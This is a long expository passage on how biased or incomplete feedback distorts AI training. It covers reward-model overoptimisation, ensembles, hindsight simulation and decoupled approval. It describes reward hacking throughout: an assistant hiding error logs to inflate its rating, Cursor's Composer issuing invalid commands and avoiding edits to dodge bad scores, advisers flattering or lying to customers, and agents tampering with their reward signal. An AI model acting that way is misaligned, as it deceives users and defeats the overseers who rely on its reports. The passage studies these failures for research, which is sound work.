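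s_e² / (s_u² + s_e²)

of the winner's lead over the average answer. This fraction is the covariance between error and score divided by the variance of the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the matching formula for the share that is real quality.

If true quality and rating error each have a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest-scoring of 100 answers will score about 3.5 points above average but be only about 1.8 points better, because half of its lead is error. With perfect scores, the chosen answer would be 2.5 points better than average.

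Fresh ratings expose the luck. If other people rate the winner again, their errors have no connection with the first rater's, and the winner's average score drops from 3.5 points above the mean to 1.8. A bias stays, because the new raters have it too. Suppose each answer also has a bias, the same for every rater, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points across answers. The table shows what the winner's lead then consists of, depending on how many ratings each answer gets before the shop chooses:

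| Ratings per answer | Quality | Bias | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 0.42 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Unlimited | 2.24 | 0.56 | 0 |

Additional ratings help the shop find a better answer, but they also increase the bias in the winner by a third. They reduce random error, so the shop's choice depends more on everything raters consistently like, including qualities that don't make an answer better.

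### Reward models pushed too far

If error is independent of quality and both follow bell curves, optimising harder always improves the true quality, though by less than the score rises. Optimising against actual reward models has given worse results than this.

Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022. Human comparisons were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its scores the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

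Simple curves fitted the gold score well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n sampling the gain in gold score was

d(g − cd),

and for reinforcement learning it was d(g − c log d), with different constants g and c for each proxy. If g were 1 and c were 0.2, best-of-n would reach its highest gold score at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per question, and would have lost the whole gain by d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after looking at up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

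A stronger KL penalty made training stop earlier along the same curve. It did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

The comparisons in this experiment contained no random error, because the gold model always picked the answer it scored higher, and no bias, because its score was the standard. The whole decline came from what the proxies had failed to learn. With human raters, the gold score corresponds to the average judgment, u + b, rather than the target quality, u. So a policy could be getting worse for the customer while people's actual ratings are still rising.

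One possible reason the gold score falls instead of just lagging behind is that some errors are enormous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, distinguish light-tailed errors, such as those that follow a bell curve, from heavy-tailed ones, where extreme values are much less rare. If one answer in a million has an error of +10,000, a policy that gives this answer 1% of the time and leaves its other answers as they were gains 100 points of average reward at a KL divergence of only about 0.08. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can get arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the starting model, despite the penalty. With light-tailed errors that are independent of quality, loosening the penalty really improves the policy. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed.

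Even light-tailed rating errors can make a policy worse if they correlate with worse answers. A fixed bonus of 0.2 points for flattery is as light-tailed as an error can be, but if flattery makes an answer 0.1 points worse, a strongly optimised policy will flatter every time and give worse answers than it could have.

Later work has asked how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

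√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The logarithm comes from the mathematics of picking a winner. M comparisons can give information about at most 2M answers, and the best of n draws from a bell curve lies only about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

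More data therefore raises the limit on improvement very slowly. If every comparison were relevant to every request, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 would raise the limit by about 12%. The allowed KL divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because optimising further mostly exploits the proxy's errors. The same law holds when raters make random mistakes, which change only its constant factor. It doesn't cover a bias that the raters share, because the gold reward is again defined as correct. Under this law, more comparisons from biased raters would justify optimising further towards what those raters like.

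*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model, also overoptimise. It adds that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but that each round helps less than the one before. One would expect this if new comparisons correct the reward model's accidental errors but repeat the raters' own errors.

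### Averaging several reward models

A developer can also train several reward models and use their average score. An answer that happens to exploit a mistake in one of them then gains little from the others. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much this helps when a policy searches for high scores. For well-behaved errors, the best of n answers overstates its quality by at most

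√(2v log n)

on average, apart from any constant offset, where v is the variance of the error in the average score. That variance follows the formula for a panel of judges with correlated errors, so adding models reduces it only to the part they share.

If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the search covers 100 answers, the limit is 3.0 points with one reward model and 1.4 with five whose errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.4, the limit with five models is 2.2, and adding more models cannot bring it below 1.9. Searching over 10,000 answers instead of 100 raises all these figures by 41%.

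Comparing the models' scores, like comparing human judges' ratings, can uncover only the errors they don't share. Afrin and Shihab prove that shared errors can't be detected from the scores alone. If five reward models all add 0.2 for flattery, they produce the same scores as five accurate models would in a world where flattery really is worth 0.2. Using the lowest of the five scores is more cautious than averaging them, but it doesn't remove the error, because the lowest score also includes the extra 0.2.

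The developer needs a measure of quality from outside the ensemble to tell the two cases apart. Noise in that measure looks just like an error that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside measures with unrelated errors, so that the noise cancels when the developer combines them. The shop might use a check of the specifications and a judge from outside the ensemble.

Experiments mostly support this. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2023 study in which Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models often reduce overoptimisation, and reduce it more when the reward models are built on separately pretrained models than when they differ only in later training. Even then, the policy learned to produce some faults that every reward model in the ensemble scored too highly.

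### Telling the model who is judging

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) accept that the feedback is biased and try to stop the model from treating it as the standard. They add a description of the evaluator to every training example. After training, they give the model a description of a better evaluator than any in its training data and hope the model will behave accordingly.

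In one experiment by Harris and colleagues, a user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem and the model had to say whether it was right. The model received a reward of 1 for calling a wrong answer wrong and a reward of s for calling it right, where s measured how suggestible the evaluator was and ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. If all these values are equally likely, a model that doesn't know s gets the same average reward for agreeing with a mistake as for correcting it. Harris and colleagues put the evaluator's suggestibility in the prompt, then tested the model with a description of an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all.

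Models trained with the description agreed with 21.6% of wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without it. Models trained with random descriptions agreed with 47.6%, so the extra text alone had no effect. The model learned to use the description in only six of the nine training runs, and in the other three it stayed about as sycophantic as before.

In the other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on answers to political questions, all of which leaned left or right, with or without labels for the slant. When they then asked for unbiased answers, the model trained with labels was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% for the one trained without. The original model, before this training, was even-handed in 82.0% of cases, although it refused to answer more often. The labels therefore prevented less than half of the drop caused by the slanted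 examples. The grader was another language model from the same family as the one that wrote the training examples, so Harris and colleagues treat the result as only a rough indication.

Both experiments had advantages that developers rarely have. Harris and colleagues knew each evaluator's bias because they had created it, and in the arithmetic task many evaluators already rewarded honesty more than agreement. A shop that has never noticed that its customers trust precise numbers can't describe that bias in a label. It can only hope that a phrase such as "a fully informed customer" makes the model drop biases that nobody has identified.

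### Are predictable errors fatal?

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best explanation of their ratings also predicts those errors. He claims that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised the ratings would kill the raters.

In the fictional dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, the optimist, Simplicia, points out that a network can learn to read digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. She asks why biased ratings shouldn't likewise cause "a small performance reduction, rather than … death".

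The digit experiments are only limited evidence about how reward models handle errors in human ratings. Rolnick and colleagues explicitly assume that wrong labels come from a random process, not an adversary, and they note that networks are very fragile when someone chooses the errors to do harm. In nearly all their tests, the right label was still the most common one. When reward models prefer an endorsement of the user's mistake on a third of questions, the wrong answer is in effect the most common label for those questions. They also did not search for images that the network would misread, whereas optimisation steers a policy towards answers that a reward model overrates.

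The first half of Yudkowsky's argument is largely right. Given enough data, a predictor learns the errors that raters share. But Simplicia has a point that whether maximising these errors is disastrous depends on how large they are. Suppose the score is never wrong by more than ε for any answer the policy could give. The best answer then scores at least its quality minus ε. The highest-scoring answer scores at least as much, and its quality is at most ε below its score. It is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best answer, however hard the policy optimises.

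In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, another dialogue about Yudkowsky's claim, one participant makes the same point in words, saying that an approximation is fine as long as it is roughly right everywhere. The participant thinks human ratings fail this test because in many situations they are very far from what people want. The other participant recalls trying to read as many pages a day as possible and ending up with lighter books. Page count may be a fair measure of reading for someone who keeps to the same kind of book, but the participant could raise the count by switching books.

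A score with a small average error can still be very wrong on a few answers. Suppose every answer should score 0, but one in a billion scores 10. The average squared error is 0.0000001, which no test set would detect. The optimal policy gives that answer practically every time with k = 0.05, but only about once in 45,000 times with k = 1. Real training might not find the answer at all.

Raters can have a large bias even when they only slightly prefer the worse answer. Suppose a customer believes that ordinary screws will hold a heavy television on a plasterboard wall, and the adviser can agree or object. Suppose also that agreeing is 10 points worse for the customer. If the raters share the customer's belief, they may prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons, a lead of 0.2 points, so their bias is 10.2 points. If optimisation then raises the share of agreeing answers from 10% to 86%,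 customers lose an average of 7.6 points.

Yudkowsky's argument is about systems far more capable than the ones in these experiments, and the evidence on how capability affects the problem is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters overoptimised by about the same amount. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that two sizes are limited evidence. It cites one study in which more capable agents often exploited faulty rewards more, and another in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion. These results don't show that a system trained on biased ratings would be lethal, or put a limit on the errors that a much better search could find.

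A developer can at least look for large errors where training is most likely to push the policy towards them. The shop could have someone check the facts, including details such as the screws, in the new answers with the highest predicted ratings, rather than in a random sample of old chats.

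## Training on simulated hindsight

A shop that simulates deliveries doesn't have to wait for real ones, and its customers avoid the bad purchases. Liang and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), which they published in the Findings of ACL 2026, a volume of papers from a large conference on language technology.

### From a chat to an imaginary delivery

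RLHS collects its training judgments in four steps:

1. A simulated customer with an absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, talks to the adviser, which can read the specifications of three products.
2. The customer thinks the conversation over and buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A world model, meaning a model that predicts what follows from an action, generates the result, such as whether the product meets the requirement.
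4. The judge reads the chat and the result, does the same for a second shop's adviser, and picks the more satisfactory service.

The rest is ordinary training on comparisons, with or without a reward model. In the main experiments, Llama-3.1-70B served as both judge and world model, and the advisers were smaller Llama models.

Liang and colleagues distinguish two amounts of hindsight. With partial hindsight, the judge learns only some of what happened, as a real customer would. With oracle hindsight, the judge gets all the information.

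### Why a false claim stops paying

Let s be a possible state of the world, such as "this television has 8K resolution", and let U(s) be the benefit the customer can expect if s is true. A judgment at the end of the chat rests on the foresight value,

Σ b(s) U(s),

where b(s) is the probability the customer gives to s after talking to the adviser. RLHS replaces this with the hindsight value,

Σ w(s) U(s),

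where w(s) is the world model's probability for s.

Suppose the customer wants 8K and the only affordable set is 4K. As before, a perfect purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If the adviser admits that the set is 4K, the customer buys nothing and the value is 0. If the adviser lies and the customer becomes 95% sure of getting 8K, the foresight value of buying is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so training on foresight rewards the lie.

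Suppose the world model wrongly makes this set 8K in 10% of its simulations. The hindsight value of buying is then 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the honest answer still scores higher. A more convincing lie would raise b(s) further but leave w(s) at 10%.

This works only if the world model's predictions don't depend on what the adviser said. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. If the prompt included the conversation and the model's predictions followed the adviser's false claim, the model would simulate an 8K television, and training would again reward the lie.

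### How much hindsight is enough

Hindsight always stops somewhere. Suppose the customer's reward in each period lies between r_min and r_max, and each period counts γ times as much as the one before. If the judge sees N periods, then leaving out the rest can change the comparison between two actions by at most

γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

which is the sum of the largest possible differences in all the missing periods. With monthly rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 9 points at N = 0, about 2.5 after a year and 0.2 after three years.

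Liang and colleagues combine this limit with the Bradley–Terry formula. If one action is really 1 point better, a judge who saw the whole future would prefer it 73% of the time. A judge who saw only three years of it would prefer that action between 69% and 77% of the time. With long enough hindsight, the two judges' preference rates become almost identical.

The theorem assumes the judge's only other error is random. Suppose the judge also adds 0.5 points for a friendly manner, and a friendly adviser's recommendation is 0.3 points worse than a blunt one's. The friendly adviser then leads by 0.2 points and wins 55% of comparisons, even if the judge sees the entire future. The bound also has no term for errors in the simulated outcomes, so it applies to simulation only to the extent that the world model is accurate.

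### What happened to the advice

Liang and colleagues trained a Llama-2-7B adviser with DPO, which learns directly from the comparisons, and with PPO, which trains the adviser against a reward model:

| Training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, judgment at the end of the chat | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, simulated hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, judgment at the end of the chat | 0.97 | −0.71 |
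| PPO, simulated hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, simulated hindsight from a weaker world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Only an unsuitable purchase has negative utility, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. They were still almost perfectly satisfied at the end of the chat. Without hindsight, PPO did significantly more harm than DPO, as one might expect, since it searches harder for responses the reward model overrates.

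Simulated hindsight made the advice better than no advice, but its score of 0.18 is still far below the 1 that a customer gets from buying the cheapest suitable product. The weaker world model, which was the adviser's own 7-billion-parameter model, simulated outcomes less accurately but lowered the score by only 0.06 points. This fits the argument that a world model's mistakes do limited harm when the adviser can't influence them.

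The training also affected answers unrelated to shopping. Before training, a Llama-3-8B model was right 57% of the time when judging whether an answer to a question was made up. Its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, after training on end-of-chat judgments in the shop, and was 58% after training with simulated hindsight.

Two hundred people then tried advisers based on Llama-3-8B, half using each version. After learning the result, buyers rated the service again and decided whether to return the product.

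| | End-of-chat training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the best evidence against foresight judgments. A developer who had only these ratings would have seen no real difference between the two advisers and might have kept the worse one.

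The study covered only ten shopping scenarios, and participants saw replies that the models had written in advance. It therefore measured people's reactions to those replies fairly precisely, but it is weaker evidence about other conversations. A language model made all the judgments used to train the advisers, and the participants only tested the advisers after training.

Liang and colleagues compared that model with people in ten scenarios. Its preferred shop matched the majority choice of 30 participants in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. The ten matches are encouraging, but a judge that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of matching it in every scenario. The comparison also can't reveal a bias that the model shares with most people.

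### What the judge still doesn't find out

Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks and wants the cheapest one. The shop has suitable models for $950 and $770, but the adviser trained with partial hindsight presents the $950 model as the only suitable choice. The customer buys it and has no complaint because the racks adjust. But the customer has paid $180 too much, which reduces the utility from 1 to 0.81.

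Customers who buy nothing find out even less, and they never have a bad delivery to report, so training can make an adviser too cautious.

A simulator could fill in some of this missing information. Unlike a real shop, it can play out the purchase a customer didn't make and show the judge both results. It can also repeat one purchase many times, so a single unlucky breakdown doesn't decide the rating. Oracle hindsight partly does this, but it requires a simulator that contains the facts about every product.

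The dishwasher customer judged the advice without seeing everything that mattered. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does in such cases. Their judge sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and rates the average value of what might have happened according to that belief. For any policy, let J be its true average value and J_obs its average value in the judge's eyes. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the judge overestimates what happened, counting underestimates as zero, and let E⁻ be the average underestimate. Then

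J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.

If the policy that is really best does not look best, and the one that looks best is not really best, then moving from the first to the second raises J_obs and lowers J. The difference J_obs − J therefore grows, so E⁺ must rise, E⁻ must fall, or both. Lang and colleagues call a rise in E⁺ deceptive inflation, because the policy looks better than it is. When E⁻ falls, which they call overjustification, the policy wastes effort on showing the judge how well it did.

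One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the judge reads. Suppose an installation works half the time and is then worth 6 points. A failure is worth −5 points if the user sees the error and −6 if the assistant hides it, because the user then has to hunt for the fault. Installing openly is worth 0.5 points on average, while hiding errors is worth 0. But a judge who sees no message may think the assistant probably never tried to install anything, which would be worth 0. If the judge thinks there's only a 10% chance of a hidden failure, they score the silent log −0.6 instead of −6. Hiding errors then scores 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.7 points on average, so training favours it. Installing openly would score higher only if the judge put the chance of a hidden failure above 83%.

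A suspicious judge causes the opposite problem. In another of their examples, a successful installation normally produces no message. If the judge assumes that silence means the assistant skipped the installation, the assistant learns to produce long logs that the user doesn't want, to prove it did the work.

Liang and colleagues regard their problem as different from Lang's, because their customers mispredict the future while Lang's judges lack information about the present. The dishwasher example shows that solving the first problem doesn't solve the second, because the customer with partial hindsight knew the result of the purchase but not that a cheaper dishwasher would have been enough.

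### Correcting for what the judge believed

If a developer knows what the judge believed, they may be able to interpret the rating correctly without showing the judge anything more. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small versions of the software examples, using artificial judges whose beliefs they knew exactly. Training that took the beliefs into account found the best policy in three of the four, while ordinary RLHF never found it. Lang and colleagues attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the judgments didn't contain enough information to identify the best policy.

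The judge's missing information is a more basic problem than a shortage of data. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the judge rates both cases the same. Even infinitely many ratings would reveal only the average value of the two cases, and a reward model could fit every rating perfectly while greatly overvaluing the case where the assistant was set to hide errors.

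Specifying a judge's belief about every possible course of events is impractical outside such toy examples. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs by a limited set of features. The judge's rating is the sum of the features the judge believes are present, each weighted by how much the judge values it.

Suppose one customer believes a television is 8K, finds the adviser friendly, and gives the service 5 points. Another customer with the same preferences also finds the adviser friendly but knows the set is 4K, and gives 2. Friendliness is then worth 2 points and 8K is worth 3. If the first customer's set is really 4K, the developer can lower that chat's score from 5 to 2 and still learn that customers want 8K. But if every customer who found the adviser friendly also believed the set was 8K, the developer would know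 only that the two together are worth 5. Lang and Forré prove that the separate values can be recovered when the judge's beliefs vary enough to cover all the combinations of features that can occur.

Their paper is theoretical, and they admit that nobody has a list of the features people use. They propose using the internal representations of large language models instead, which would work if the features people care about are simple combinations of the models' own. Even then, the method corrects only false beliefs about what happened, so if friendliness isn't part of the target quality, its 2 points are still a bias.

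### World models that are wrong in one direction

The shop is an easy test for hindsight simulation because a program could tell from a product's specifications whether it meets the requirement, without a world model. The method would be more useful for advice whose results nobody can look up, but the world model would then have to forecast those results, and its forecasts may be biased in one direction.

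In the earlier example, the world model wrongly simulated a 4K set as 8K 10% of the time. If it did so 60% of the time, buying the set would have a hindsight value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, compared with 0 for buying nothing. The adviser still couldn't change the world model's predictions, but it would get more reward for persuading customers to buy that set than for advising against it. The independence that Liang and colleagues rely on therefore removes the reward for misleading the judge about an outcome, but not the reward for steering customers towards outcomes that the world model gets wrong.

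*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) generalises this. It calls a world model exploitable if one policy is better than another in reality but the world model ranks it as worse. When policies can vary continuously, such a pair exists unless the real ranking and the model's ranking are identical or one of them rates every policy equally. The paper also proves that any such case is equivalent to one in which the world model is right and the reward is wrong. An error in simulated hindsight can therefore act like a bias in the judge.

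The theorem guarantees only that some pair of policies is in the wrong order. The difference may be tiny, and training may never come across it. For larger mistakes there is a safe horizon. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the world model misplaces when predicting the next step, over all situations and actions, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. The world model can't reverse a real difference of more than 1 point and replace it with an opposite one of more than 1 point, as long as

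1 / (1 − γ) ≤ 1 + 1/√δ.

The left side is roughly how many steps ahead the rewards still matter. It can be up to 11 when δ = 0.01 and up to 101 when δ = 0.0001, so looking about ten times as far ahead requires a world model a hundred times as accurate.

Simulator errors weaken the case for long hindsight. With real outcomes, showing the judge another month always reduces the possible error. Leaving out a month can distort a comparison between two actions by at most one month's range of rewards, but a simulated month can distort it by up to twice as much if the simulator overrates one action and underrates the other. In the worst case, simulating further can therefore do more harm than stopping once the simulation is more likely than not to have departed from what would really happen. With a 2% chance of departing each month, a simulation reaches that point after about three years.

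Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, simulate this kind of long-range consequence. A language model lists events that might follow if people acted on a piece of advice, then events that might follow from those, and estimates how likely and serious each one is. It also describes how the events would affect particular groups, such as small business owners. The adviser revises its answer in response, and training then favours the revised answers. On three existing safety tests, the revised answers won more than 70% of comparisons with strong alternatives on average, though the advantage was smaller in some comparisons. When GPT-4o-mini served as both adviser and simulator, its answers beat the best of several ordinary attempts 52% to 39% on one test. Sun and colleagues point out that the simulator doesn't need good values, because it only predicts events. However, the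 method depends on accurate predictions, and the win rates don't measure their accuracy.

A world model can also become less reliable during training. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), one model makes proposals, and a second predicts how well each will work and supplies the reward. The researchers carried out four proposals in each of 60 test situations and compared the real results with the predictions. At first, a fixed predictor was about as reliable as one recalibrated during training, but it became less reliable as the first model's proposals changed. *RENEW* (2026) proposes using people's preferences to correct such faults in a world model, which would help where people can recognise an implausible outcome.

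### Simulated customers are too easy to please

RLHS also depends on a realistic customer and judge. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) points out that most work training assistants with simulated users relies on a language model to play the user. Such users are more predictable and cooperative than people.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. Both groups brought the same 165 airline and shopping problems to the same customer-service agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. People wrote short, incomplete messages and got annoyed, while the simulated users tended to be polite and to supply all the details at once.

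GPT-5.1, acting as a judge, rated the agent 1.11 points higher than people did on human-likeness and 0.83 points higher on willingness to use it again, but 0.15 points lower on task success. Adding the same amount to every chat's score would not change which chat wins, but scoring manner higher and results lower than people do could.

More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues told one simulator how real customers differed from it, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Their human participants were also playing assigned roles, so the gap between simulators and real customers may be different.

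Simulated users can make an agent look better or worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that they underestimated an agent's success on the hardest tasks, where it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants, and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, where it succeeded with 39.0%. A developer therefore can't correct the simulated results by subtracting a constant.

### Training on what real users say afterwards

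Some companies already train on judgments that real users give after seeing a result, though the delays are short. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks randomly chosen viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they just watched matches their interests. Because the survey covers only a small share of viewings, Meta trains a model on the answers to predict the missing ratings, and uses the predictions to help decide which videos to show.

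The predictor agreed with viewers' answers 71.5% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the rules Meta had used before. In a trial with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. The same survey supplied the training data and measured the improvement, so if viewers overrate videos that flatter them, showing more of those videos would raise the ratings.

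People who answer a survey may have different tastes from those who don't. Meta gives more weight to answers from groups that respond less often. This removes the bias if people who answer are typical of their group, but not if annoyed viewers in every group skip the survey.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its programming agent, Composer, on what users do instead of on a survey. Users' responses usually arrive within an hour, and the company can release a new version every five hours. In a trial, the agent's changes stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Training on real users avoids the errors of a simulator, but the signal is noisy, so each update needs a lot of data.

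It can also leave out the cases that matter. Cursor at first discarded examples in which its agent, Composer, had issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid a bad score. Later it began asking users questions instead of making risky changes, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Similarly, if customers who buy nothing aren't scored, an adviser could avoid bad scores by talking customers out of any purchase that might go wrong.

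Jackson and colleagues corrected the first fault by counting invalid commands as failures. They corrected the second by changing the reward after they noticed that the agent was editing less and less. They expect future agents to work for hours before a user looks at the result, so that feedback will be rarer but "crisper". A user judging the finished program can notice problems that weren't visible after a single change, but that one judgment may have to cover dozens of changes without showing which of them caused the problems.

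## When the trained system can influence its later judges

An adviser can change what customers trust or want before they rate its advice. This differs from a bias such as trust in precise numbers, which customers probably had before they met the adviser. For example, the adviser might convince someone who came in for an 8K television that resolution doesn't matter, and a month later that customer might be delighted with a 4K set. If the target quality is how well the adviser served the wishes the customer arrived with, this delight biases the rating, and the adviser caused the bias. Waiting for the outcome won't remove the bias, and it gives the adviser more time to influence the customer.

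### Judging a future from inside it

An appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to have more paperclips. Five years after watching it, and after a lot of thought, a viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful, spends all their time making them, and thinks that everything has turned out very well. An AI that chooses actions based on how people later rate the results would therefore have a reason to show the ad.

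Suppose only one of 1,000 possible ads would convert the viewer. An AI that picks an ad at random has a 0.1% chance of choosing it, but an AI that predicts the viewer's later verdict on each ad and picks the one with the best predicted verdict will choose it every time.

Christiano and his co-authors suggest relying on how rare such manipulation is unless someone selects for it. Before showing any ad, the AI could predict how the viewer would rate a life of making paperclips after seeing each of the 1,000 ads. If the rating would be −1 after 999 of the ads and +1 after the other, the average is −0.998. Nobody has to understand how that one ad works, or even notice that it is manipulative.

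They also describe a case where averaging goes wrong. Suppose that most mixtures of gases the AI could put in the air would slowly drive people mad, and only ordinary air keeps them sane. The average verdict would then come mostly from people who have gone mad. To prevent this, the AI would have to give more weight to conditions that people are adapted to.

Let T(a) be the future that follows action a. Judging in hindsight means choosing the action for which the people living in T(a) rate T(a) most highly, so the action can affect both the future and its judges. Judging in advance means that today's judge looks at a prediction of each T(a) before anyone acts. This protects the judgment because the action cannot influence the judge. The judge may still know a lot about the consequences, because a model can predict them, as in simulated hindsight.

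### How later judgments creep back in

Today's judge can easily see that something has gone wrong in a world where people are obsessed with paperclips, but a future with unfamiliar technologies, customs and beliefs is harder to assess. A judge who can't tell whether people in that future are flourishing may rely on how happy they seem, which again rewards an AI for making them easy to please.

Later judgments can also enter today's evaluation through the information the judge receives. Today's judge can form an independent opinion of predicted camera footage of the future, but has to rely on other people's opinions if the model instead predicts reports written by people living in that future. In the extreme case, the model predicts only the rating those people would give. A shop does this when it trains a model to predict next month's customer ratings. The predicted rating is available before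 the purchase, but it still reflects the judgment of a customer whom the adviser will have had a chance to change.

Christiano has replied that the judgments needed in advance may be quite easy, much like ordinary decisions about what to do tomorrow. People would decide which influences they want, and the AI would protect them from the rest, so they wouldn't have to inspect every message for subtle manipulation. They could judge the distant future in steps. Someone in 2028 could judge whether 2029 looks good, and someone in 2029 could then judge 2030. *Eliciting latent knowledge* proposes steps of about a day, in which each person chooses which possible version of themselves tomorrow to trust with the next choice.

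Small errors could build up over so many steps. If each daily choice had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a permanent mistake, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 31%. Christiano and his co-authors accept this risk but point out that people already shape their future selves day by day, with no guarantee that it goes well. This is a reasonable answer if the AI adds no new source of error. Christiano concedes that choosing good influences may be hard, because people's views develop through contact with others who are competing to persuade them.

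### Ratings from outside the action's reach

Researchers call feedback decoupled when the rating of an action comes from a situation that the action did not affect. The idea goes back to *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017). In one of the paper's examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. The robot observes the shower's reward only while standing in it, so no reading ever contradicts this one. With decoupled feedback, the robot can receive a rating of a situation it is not in, such as a person's opinion of the shower while the robot is in the kitchen.

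Everitt and colleagues prove that a robot can sometimes learn the true rewards even if some situations distort the ratings it receives there. Suppose at most q situations do this, and ratings received anywhere else are correct. The robot can work out the true reward of a situation s′ if it can get a rating of s′ in a situation known to be safe, or in more than 2q situations. With q = 2, five situations are enough, because at least three of the ratings are correct and agree with one another.

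This guarantee applies to faulty sensors, and Everitt and colleagues warn that irrational people and mistaken evaluations probably require different assumptions. Five people who share a misconception will give the same wrong answer in all five situations.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned decoupling into a training method. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training uses only that rating.

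Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose helping or tampering. Helping deserves a score of 1, while tampering deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score the agent receives. If the agent is scored on the action it carries out, helping scores 1 and tampering scores 10. With decoupling, the extra 10 points arrive half the time, whichever action the agent submits for scoring. Helping then averages 1 + 5 = 6 and tampering averages 0 + 5 = 5, so the correct difference of 1 remains.

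Uesato and colleagues tested this in a 3D game where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks represented the agent's score, and the agent could push the blocks.

| Training signal | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
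| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

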